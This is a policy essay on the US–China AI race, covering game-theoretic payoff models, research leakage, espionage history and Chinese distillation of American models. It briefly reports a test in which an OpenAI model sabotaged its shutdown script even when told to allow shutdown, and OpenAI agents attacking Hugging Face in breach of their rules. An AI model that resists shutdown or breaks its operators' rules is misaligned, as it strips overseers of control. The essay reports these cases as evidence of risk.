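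They conclude that both governments would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only because they feared the other was doing so. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

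They also describe how the fear works in a single government. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't, which it regards as equally disastrous. It would go ahead, despite the risk to humanity, because 10 is less than 20. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 9 per cent would reverse the decision. Inspectors could therefore miss some violations, as long as they made a secret project about half as likely.

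Katzke and Futerman's argument that any non-negligible danger of catastrophe should be enough to stop states from racing holds only for states with nothing to gain from victory. If a state cares only about survival, a mutual halt leaves it safe, and racing alone adds danger for no gain. But the US government has said that it wants global dominance in AI. Suppose it values today's balance of power at 70, dominance at 100 and catastrophe at −100, and is sure to win if it races alone. Racing is then worth more than restraint if the chance of catastrophe is below 15 per cent.

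Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also try to show that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. They start with payoffs a supporter of racing might assume: 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a lone racer and 0 for its rival. They then cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of haste. They also cut the lone racer's payoff to 3 because they doubt it would gain a decisive advantage, which makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint.

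On their numbers, racing alone is also no worse than mutual restraint, which is a problem for their argument. A government certain of its rival's restraint can choose either course, but one with any doubt should race. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact figures, and they suspect that extinction would be far worse than their table implies. They also want to change the payoffs by offering benefits from cooperation. Even so, mutual restraint becomes robust only if racing alone is clearly worse than restraint, and doubt about the size of the prize is not enough to make it so.

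Rendall and colleagues' better argument is that a government that announces a race may cause the race it fears, because each side in a coordination game acts on what it expects the other to do. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no real rival fits that description. They point out that China doesn't obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that US-associated actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. If he is right, American policy has more influence over Chinese policy than supporters of racing assume.

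### Would racing buy time for safety?

Some supporters of racing treat the technology's danger as a reason to get ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for safety work at the critical moment. The KU Leuven model offers some support, since a leader that is far enough ahead chooses to pause. But the model starts with that lead already in place. A real country has to race to gain one, and its rival may speed up in response.

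Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a government that would use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend.

Another argument for speed is that researchers can learn to control powerful AI only by studying it, and may need its help, so slowing down would also delay safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument in fairness to their opponents. It is a good reason to doubt that a total halt would make AI much safer, but a weaker reason to race, because a developer can study its best system for an extra six months before building the next one, and a race takes away that time.

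### Would the other side cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that an agreement would restrain only the United States. They say American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored it. They compare this to Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, which the other powers knew about and did not punish, and to the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms-control treaties. They also think China wants an agreement because it is behind, and would try to speed up while everyone else slowed down.

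Their suspicion about motives has some theoretical support, since the follower in the KU Leuven model races against a pausing leader over a wide range of costs. But when costs are above that range, the follower pauses out of self-interest. Dodge and Hochberg don't consider whether China might fear losing control of its own AI, so they treat cheating as always worthwhile. Breaches of earlier treaties are imperfect evidence on this point, because a country that secretly built tanks did not have to worry about losing control of them.

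They also object that nobody could check compliance. The same AI model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, tools and expertise, and develop its own AI as fast as possible. They say the section of their article containing this argument is largely the work of Anthropic's Claude, with their edits. This is no reason to reject the argument, though readers might want to check its details.

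Katzke and Futerman agree that a general AI treaty would fail for much the same reason. They propose controlling only projects aimed at superintelligence, which would need data centres large enough for satellites to see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips could provide further checks. Inspectors might learn secrets a state wants to keep, but Katzke and Futerman think the stakes are high enough for governments to accept some of that risk.

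They probably underestimate how hard it would be to identify such a project. Companies that say they are aiming for superintelligence also sell current models to millions of customers, and can use similar chips for both. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not what its owner is training there. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far less computing. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run. Checks on large data centres may therefore delay a secret project for some years but not prevent it permanently.

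Even a delay could be useful, because in the repeated game an agreement only needs to expose cheating before it pays off. Dodge and Hochberg's own plan also depends on tracking chips. They report that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers whose true destination they had allegedly disguised, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought restricted chips through cloud services. If officials can't track chips well enough to enforce a treaty, they will also struggle to enforce a ban on selling them, and a treaty would at least give both governments an agreed right to inspect.

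Dodge and Hochberg also cite a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged the script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems matters a great deal. But the same evidence counts against building them as fast as possible, and they don't weigh that risk in their article.

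### The calls for restraint in 2026

Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. They point to more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They also cite a 2023 summit in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks, and the government safety institutes that followed.

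Most of this evidence comes from America and Europe, and the official evidence ends in 2024. American policy then changed direction. As Dodge and Hochberg recall, Vice President J.D. Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A government's estimate of the danger can evidently fall even while public concern remains high.

The danger became less hypothetical in the summer of 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations into how OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems can knowingly break the rules set for them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators,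 and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match that step.

Both companies' behavior fits the models. One company can admit evaluators first because it loses fairly little if its rivals refuse. But it could lose the lead by slowing down alone, so each company waits for the others, and American companies as a group wait for China.

Trump rejected the calls to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote his statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies an enormous gap between winning and losing and doesn't mention a shared danger. A government that believes this will act as if it is in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk.

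At the end of the month, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Those measures could make a given pace of development safer, which would lower c, but they do not limit the pace, and companies are not obliged to follow them. The accord also does little to build trust between the two states, because Beijing learns nothing from a report to an American company's board.

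The dialogue with China is more relevant to the models. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. Talks can help a great deal in a coordination game, where each government mainly needs to know that the other sees the danger and would rather hold back. They can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would still gain by racing. A shared account of real incidents might provide more of this reassurance than a general statement of concern, and it would be useful even if the race continued.

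But a government that meant to cheat would also attend the talks. Dodge and Hochberg dismiss China's 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation for this reason. An offer to open the largest data centres to inspection would be more convincing, because a government that meant to cheat would have far more to lose from inspection than an honest one. Neither the accord nor the dialogue, as announced, included such an offer.

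Washington's tighter late-November rules on renting chips to Chinese firms abroad may widen the American lead, making it safer for the United States to pause. They also make a pause harder for China to accept, since it would be agreeing to stay further behind. To get Beijing to stop racing, Washington will probably have to offer something that makes staying behind more acceptable.

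## What a leak is worth to a rival

A state that is behind can try to catch up by copying the leader's research. A leak therefore hurts the leader twice, because it loses the lead it paid for and its rival saves the cost of catching up. Suppose two governments are level, and one spends $10 billion on a result that puts it ahead. If the other copies the result for free, they are level again in technology, but the copier still has its $10 billion and can go ahead by spending it on the next result.

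### How leakage shrinks a lead

Spillover is the share of one side's research that ends up helping the other side. Call it s, and suppose that two states have done X and Y units of research on different problems. The first can then use X + sY and the second can use Y + sX, so the first state's lead is

(1 − s)(X − Y)

With 100 units of research against 60, leakage has this effect:

| s | First state can use | Second state can use | Lead |
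|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 0 |

The formula also holds if both states follow the same path and one is 40 steps behind. If the follower learns a share s of the steps it lacks, the lead is 40 × (1 − s). In that case only the follower gains, and it can't overtake the leader by copying.

With leakage, each extra unit of research adds only 1 − s to the lead. The leader has to raise its research from 100 to 140 to restore its lead of 40 when s is 0.5, and to 260 when s is 0.8.

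Leakage in one direction can be worse for the leader. Suppose the leader produces 100 units of research and its rival produces 60 on different problems. If half the leader's results leak and none of the rival's do, the rival can use 60 + 50 = 110 units against the leader's 100. It then leads despite having done much less research. An open country racing a secretive one has reason to fear this outcome.

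Stopping a leak is worth more to a government with a larger prize gap, the difference in value between coming first and coming second. Suppose a state's chance of coming first equals its share of the usable research. If the leader has produced 100 units and its rival 60, the leader's chance is 62.5 per cent without leakage and 54.2 per cent when half of each side's research leaks to the other. Preventing that 8.3-point drop is worth 3.3 to a leader with a prize gap of 40, and 13.3 to one with a gap of 160.

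### Less spending, closer rivals

A tax on research should discourage it. The Belgian economists d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out by how much for two firms that sell the same product. Each firm first chooses how much research to do. The research lowers its own production costs, and a share s of the saving also reaches its rival. The firms then choose how much to produce. Each firm's research comes to

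m(2 − s) / (4.5k − (2 − s)(1 + s))

where m is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of production before any research. The number k is larger when research is more expensive or when extra output pushes the price down faster.

With m = 1 and k = 2, each firm does 0.29 units of research if nothing leaks, 0.22 if half leaks and 0.14 if nearly everything does. But each firm also learns from the other's research. Together, its own research and what it learns lower its costs by 0.29 without leakage, by 0.33 when half leaks and by 0.29 when nearly everything does. In this example, near-total leakage halves each firm's research but leaves its technology as advanced as it would be without leakage.

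The spending contest between states gives a similar result. Without leakage, each of two equal states spends a quarter of the prize gap. If a share s of each side's research reaches the other, each spends

(A − B) / 4 × (1 − s) / (1 + s)

With a gap of 160, each state's spending falls from 40 to 13.3 when half the research leaks. The odds are still even, so each state's expected payoff rises from −20 to 6.7. Both are better off because they waste less trying to outdo each other.

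However, neither government would choose to leak. If one stops its own leaks while its rival's continue, and the budgets stay the same, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent. That gain is worth 16, more than it spends on research. But if both stop their leaks, each goes back to spending 40 with an expected payoff of −20, so secrecy can itself be a prisoner's dilemma.

This result doesn't account for the danger that a hasty race poses to every state. Leaks bring rivals closer to parity, and in the KU Leuven model a state gains most from racing at parity. A government could therefore spend less on research and still be more willing to cut corners on safety.

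A large, one-time theft is more likely to speed up a race than a steady leak. With a steady leak, whatever a state gains by sprinting soon reaches its rival, so it has less reason to sprint. A single theft doesn't weaken that incentive. Suppose the follower jumps overnight from 60 units of research to the leader's 100, and the leader then fixes its security. The two states are now level, and each later unit counts in full toward a lead because it no longer leaks.

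d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also asked what happens when firms choose their research budgets together. If nothing leaks, cooperation cuts each firm's research from 0.29 to 0.13 in the example, because each firm's progress takes business from the other. If nearly everything leaks, cooperation raises research from 0.14 to 0.40, because each firm's work now helps its partner. The result depends on firms caring about their joint profits. A government that fears a rival's success would not welcome the help its research gave that rival, so leakage alone is unlikely to turn competing states into research partners.

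### What spies gave the Soviet bomb

Soviet spies obtained valuable secrets about the atomic bomb, and historians have tried to estimate how much time these saved the Soviet program. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's 1995 summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, Soviet researchers learned of American and German nuclear progress from a *New York Times* article in 1940. By September 1941, a spy in London had confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb.

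The most important source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who worked at Los Alamos from 1944. He passed on key information about implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium to set off a nuclear explosion. The Independent's review of Holloway's book names John Cairncross, Donald Maclean and Alan Nunn May among the other sources, and compares what they sent to a running commentary on the Manhattan Project.

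The Soviet Union made little use of this commentary during the war and was still far behind in 1944. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after the bombing of Hiroshima. According to The New York Review of Books, Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work, then followed the American route, working on both plutonium and uranium-235. On 29 August 1949 his team tested what a review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* calls Fuchs's recipe for plutonium implosion.

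Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly modest. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts an interview in which Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the bomb, put the saving at one or two years at most. He may have wanted to protect his colleagues' reputation. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the project had succeeded because of their information, which angered the scientists so much that they published the secret record. The scientists admitted the intelligence had spared them false trails, but said they still had to answer many of the questions themselves.

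Flerov pointed out that the Soviets also had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium at home. Uranium was scarce there, so the programme relied on supplies from East Germany and Czechoslovakia while prospectors searched Central Asia, where prisoners later worked the mines. By the Soviets' own account, the uranium they seized at the end of the war saved them at least a year, which may be about as much time as the design of the bomb saved them.

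If espionage saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years, the four-year American lead would have been four and a half to six years without it. Leaks therefore shortened the lead by between a ninth and a third. That share is small even though spies had supplied a working design, because most of the Manhattan Project's money had gone into plants, and the Soviet Union still had to build its own.

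A short delay can matter a great deal if a crisis falls within it, which is one reason governments guard even leads they expect to lose. History Today's reviewer thinks that saving the Soviets a year or two seems insignificant beside decades of nuclear confrontation. But the Korean War began ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test, and another year or two of American monopoly would have covered at least part of it. Nobody knows whether Washington would have acted differently.

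### Twenty years of East German espionage

Judging how much espionage usually helps takes more than one bomb project, and East Germany provides a much larger sample. A database of its foreign intelligence service survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West sent between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source's code name and keywords for each.

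Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used these records to estimate that the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same effect as productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would have been, and puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

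In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match most of the items to 16 industries. They then calculated each industry's productivity in both countries, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and equipment. For each industry, they compared the change in the productivity gap over three years with the amount of information that had arrived in the three years before. They allowed for patents, the size of the existing gap, and lasting differences between industries.

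The Stasi, the East German security service, might have sent spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. To test for this, Glitz and Meyersson estimated the effect again using informants already in place in 1970, and then using informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both estimates were larger than the main one. They also checked whether the stolen information predicted changes in 18 other countries' productivity relative to West Germany's. It generally did not, as one would expect if only East Germany had the information.

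The size of the effect is still uncertain. The 2017 version put the loss without espionage at about 6 per cent, less than half the published figure. East German statistics are also hard to compare with Western ones, because prices there did not reflect supply and demand.

Most of the benefit came from a few items. The Stasi rated less than 3 per cent of the items it assessed "very valuable", but each of these had roughly 70 times the effect of an average item. The ratings were an imperfect guide, since items with low ratings seem to have helped more than those rated "valuable".

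Espionage also helped most where East Germany was already close behind. The effect was six times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gap as in the quarter with the second-largest gap. In the quarter with the largest gap, Glitz and Meyersson could not detect an effect. East German engineers presumably needed to understand a field well before they could use its secrets. China's AI developers are only months behind, so they are probably well placed to use any secrets they obtain.

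However, industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that they did less research of their own. In the 2017 estimates, this drop in research cancelled about a quarter of the benefit. In an interview quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson said that espionage is a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

In electronics, East Germany stole a great deal and still fell further behind West Germany, though by less than it would have without espionage. In 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state-owned optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. By 1988 informants had delivered manufacturing information and an actual chip, but according to the records, the request was only partly fulfilled. West German productivity in the electronics industry was 376 per cent higher than East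 German productivity in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989. Without espionage, according to the 2017 estimates, the gap would have reached 562 per cent.

The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the programme a failure because its secrecy clashed with the openness that good research needs. Glitz and Meyersson call it a success because its economic return was far greater than the intelligence service's known operating budget. They are measuring different things, since a programme can repay its cost and still leave a country dependent on others for new ideas.

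The Soviet Union seems to have done worse with stolen industrial technology. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), its acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany's spying had no measurable effect on West Germany's own productivity growth. West German firms could still use everything the East had copied, and they lost few customers because the two economies hardly competed. A leak therefore does harm mainly when the two sides are rivals. The same theft would be more serious between the United States and China, which compete for both markets and military power.

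East Germany turned to espionage largely because the West restricted its access to advanced technology. American chip controls give China a similar motive. A state that uses controls to protect its lead should therefore expect its rival to try harder to steal technology it can no longer buy.

### Why plans may not be enough

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that advanced weapons have become much harder to copy because they are so much more complex. They argue that this added difficulty outweighs the help a country behind the frontier gets from the leader's research, the internet and global trade, though people often assume that such help lets it catch up cheaply. Their two main cases are Germany's naval competition with Britain between 1890 and 1915, and China's attempts to copy American stealth fighters.

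An article in The Washington Post used jet engines as an example. China had so far failed to produce powerful and reliable engines for its most advanced fighters, despite its efforts to copy Western weapons. It had not mastered the materials and processes for making parts in which a tiny deviation can cause serious trouble. A plan shows the shape of a part, but engineers often learn to make it reliably only after many poor attempts.

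The final stages are especially hard. Engineers on the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the project's cost. The Gillis add that knowing exactly how to produce one material could be the turning point for a country already at this stage. This fits the East German finding that secrets helped most in industries that had nearly caught up.

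Their argument applies less well to simpler weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that many industrialised countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, so complexity may do little to stop them spreading. A state can therefore be safe from imitation in one technology but not in another.

How much a rival gains from an AI leak depends on what leaks. The machines that make advanced chips are at least as hard to copy as jet engines. Model weights are the easiest to copy, because the copied file is an exact duplicate of the finished product. Algorithmic insights lie in between, because a written description may leave out practical knowledge that only an experienced team has.

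### Weights, insights and outputs

A rival could copy a model's weights, learn the insights behind it, or train its own model on the original's outputs. How much this helps depends on what the rival already has.

| What the rival obtains | What it can do at once | What it still needs | How long the benefit lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the complete model | Chips to run it on | Until its own models are as good |
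| Insights | Plan better training runs | Skilled staff, and chips for training | Until it would have found them itself, or better methods replace them |
| Outputs | Train a partial copy | A good model of its own, chips for training, and access to the original | Until the copy is out of date |

Leaked weights give the fastest gain, but a rival with few chips can use them only on a limited scale. One H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding a single copy of a two-terabyte model takes at least 15 chips. Any serious developer can afford that, but running enough copies to serve a whole economy or automate a large research programme takes far more chips.

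*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's power will depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. China, with roughly a sixteenth of America's computing power, could match the quality of a stolen model but not the amount of work the United States gets from it. A shortage of chips would limit a thief less in cyber operations, where a few copies of the model might find a software flaw that opens thousands of systems.

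Stolen weights also go out of date. Suppose a rival six months behind steals the leader's newest model but learns nothing from it that speeds up its own research. Six months later, the rival has built a model as good as the stolen one, and the leader is six months ahead again. The gap grows from zero to six months, so it averages three months over that period instead of six.

The theft is worth much more when the lead is longer. With a lead of twelve months, it would narrow the gap by six months on average, and the benefit would last twice as long as with a six-month lead. Doubling the lead therefore makes the theft four times as valuable, so the further ahead a developer is, the more it has to lose from a single copied file.

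This calculation probably understates the benefit. The rival could use the stolen model to write code for its own research, or train its next model on the stolen one's answers. It could also start from the stolen weights and train them further. If any of this speeds up its research, the rival will not fall all the way back to six months behind.

A leaked insight helps a rival only once the rival uses it to train a model. An insight that halved the computing needed for training would narrow the gap by about three months, since each doubling of computing power does roughly the same. If the rival would have found the insight anyway after six months, the gap is three months narrower for half a year, which is about the same gain as from the stolen weights in the first example. If the rival would have needed two years, it gains about four times as much.

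Few insights are likely to be that large, though several smaller ones can add up. They are also worth less when researchers in different places reach the same answer independently, as Huntington observed of weapons scientists. But insights are useful to a country short of chips, because a more efficient method lets it do more with the chips it has. Knowing which experiments failed also saves such a country computing time, much as intelligence spared Soviet physicists from following false trails.

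Insights may also be harder to keep secret than model weights. In a correction to their earlier paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggest that general research leaks more readily than work on a specific product. A training method that improves any model is general in this sense. A set of weights is a specific product, and its owner can at least identify the computers that hold it.

A model's outputs reveal the least about how it works. A rival that trains on them, a process called distillation, can reproduce abilities that show up in the answers it collects but may miss those its questions never tested. It also needs a fairly good model of its own. But it can repeat the process with each new release, so it can keep gaining in a way that a single theft wouldn't allow.

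The spillover formula gives a rough estimate of what all these routes are worth together. ChinaTalk estimates that following American work halves China's lag, which corresponds to an s of about 0.5. Espionage shortened the American lead in nuclear weapons by less, between a ninth and a third. ChinaTalk's estimate includes published papers and other lawful learning, so it can't show how much China has gained from theft. But it suggests that a good deal would still leak even with perfect protection against spies.

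The value of a leak also depends on who obtains it. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to protect weights chiefly from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. A group with no researchers would have little use for a better training method, but it could run a stolen model on rented chips. A rival state with excellent researchers but too few chips could gain more from the method.

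## How AI research leaks today, and how well it is guarded

American officials say Chinese companies get much of what they want from American AI developers by asking American models millions of questions and training their own models on the answers. Employees and hackers can take things that a model's answers don't reveal, such as the design of a data centre, but far fewer of those cases are public.

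### Copying through a model's answers

Distillation is common and often harmless. A developer may distil its own large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

In February 2026, OpenAI warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to reproduce the performance of models from OpenAI and other American developers (Eadicicco, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign*). Anthropic made a similar accusation that month against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. By Anthropic's count, the three companies had sent its Claude models more than 16 million queries (The Korea Daily, *China AI Espionage*, 2026).

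The White House took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote to federal agencies that groups based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" through tens of thousands of accounts. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he said the government would share intelligence with American companies, help them build defences and look for ways to hold the foreign groups accountable. In the summer he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

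On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, went further in a joint advisory with the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. They alleged that since late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) in millions of exchanges with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as writing that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy".

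The agencies also said DeepSeek had used 12 American models, including four versions of Claude and five of ChatGPT, to improve skills such as writing and carrying out tasks as an agent. Moonshot had allegedly used 18 to improve its models' coding, data analysis and image handling. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. But CyberScoop reports that they described Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice, not directing it. That would fit Beijing's general practice of leaving training methods to the companies.

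China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. It told CNN that it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the US" and that China's progress came from its own effort and international cooperation.

Artists, authors and media organisations are suing American developers for training on copyrighted work without permission. This weakens the developers' moral complaint about distillation, but it doesn't change the US government's strategic worry that a rival is catching up cheaply.

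### How much of China's progress distillation explains

American officials' claims about distillation are hard to reconcile. Kratsios argued in April that distilled models only appear to match American ones and rest on "fragile foundations". In September, the three agencies said distillation let Chinese developers keep closing the gap without paying for the computing, electricity and basic research that a frontier model requires, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. If the copied abilities were mostly superficial, they would do little to close the gap. Both claims could be partly true if distillation gives a model real skills that its developer would struggle to improve without further access to American models.

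The number of queries is a poor guide to how much the companies gained. If each of the 16 million answers were 1,000 tokens long, they would total 16 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions a frontier model trains on. They could still matter a great deal, because developers can use them in the later rounds of training, where a modest number of well-worked solutions can teach a model how to approach hard problems.

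ChinaTalk estimates that following American work saves China about seven months. That is a rough upper limit on the time saved by distillation, since the estimate also covers lawful learning.

Chinese companies may also have more computing power than American rules allow. According to The Korea Daily, an American non-profit claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips to develop models. If that is right, some of the progress officials attribute to distillation came from those chips.

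A better test would be to block most distillation and see whether Chinese models fell further behind. The American lead may now be widening, but Washington tightened its rules on rented chips at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which measure was responsible. The public evidence supports the claim that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, but not yet the claim that distillation is the core of their success.

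### Theft by an employee

The best-documented insider theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files from Google's network to a personal account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They could have helped a rival train its own model, though they would not have given it a finished one.

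Ding was building a career in China at the same time. A start-up called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that said of Google's computing platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding also applied to a Chinese government talent programme. According to the US Department of Justice, he wrote in his application that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

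In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage convictions in August, ruling that prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, MLex reported in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

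The case shows a limit of using espionage law to prevent leaks. To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove whom the thief meant to help. But the harm to the United States depends on who ends up with the files, so an engineer who only wants to get rich from a Chinese start-up could do as much damage as a spy.

The case also suggests that Google's defences were weak. The uploads went on for about a year, and Ding still worked at Google seven months after they ended, when he downloaded the material to his own computer. A trained spy would probably have done better than Ding, whose theft Chhabria called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, although at the sentencing he described it as systematic and brazen.

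### Staff who change employer

A researcher who changes jobs may take as much useful knowledge as a thief would, usually without breaking any law. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025. Nobody has publicly suggested that he took any documents, but he will remember much of what he learned at OpenAI.

Trade-secret law can cover this kind of knowledge, but courts find it hard to separate a former employer's secrets from a researcher's general skill. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, also does not enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. This channel is probably the hardest to measure, because companies cannot log what a person remembers.

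### Break-ins and stolen weights

Few intrusions at AI developers are public. In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The hacker took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI. The case suggests that algorithmic insights are easier to steal than model weights, because employees discuss them in ordinary office software.

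OpenAI's agents carried out the best-known intrusion of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face. Developers therefore have to guard against people and AI systems, including their own systems.

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The closest well-known case is from March 2023, when someone posted online the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta had given to selected researchers. LLaMA was less capable than the best models of the time, and a few months later Meta released its successor's weights for anyone to download.

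The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights. Companies may not notice the copying, and those that do have commercial reasons to stay quiet. A government might also want to hide what it knows from the thief. But one might expect a state that had stolen the best American model to show some sudden gain, and Chinese developers' public models have stayed several months behind.

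### Open publication

Developers also publish a lot of their research deliberately. In 2017, a team at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's frontier models, and developers around the world have built on it. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model and a paper on how it trained the model, so American developers could study the method.

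Open-weight releases can help a rival advance even though they aren't leaks. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing the gap with the United States. One likely reason is that Chinese developers can build on each other's models instead of repeating the same work.

Universities are a less clear case, because academics usually intend to publish but may not know who is funding them or why. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in September 2026 that a research institution linked to China had paid for AI and cybersecurity research in Britain and quietly passed the findings to Chinese intelligence. The Korea Daily reported that more than 100 researchers may have helped unknowingly. If they were going to publish anyway, Chinese intelligence mainly gained early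 access to the findings and some influence over what they studied.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND researchers led by Sella Nevo proposed a scale for rating how well a developer protects its weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
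| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

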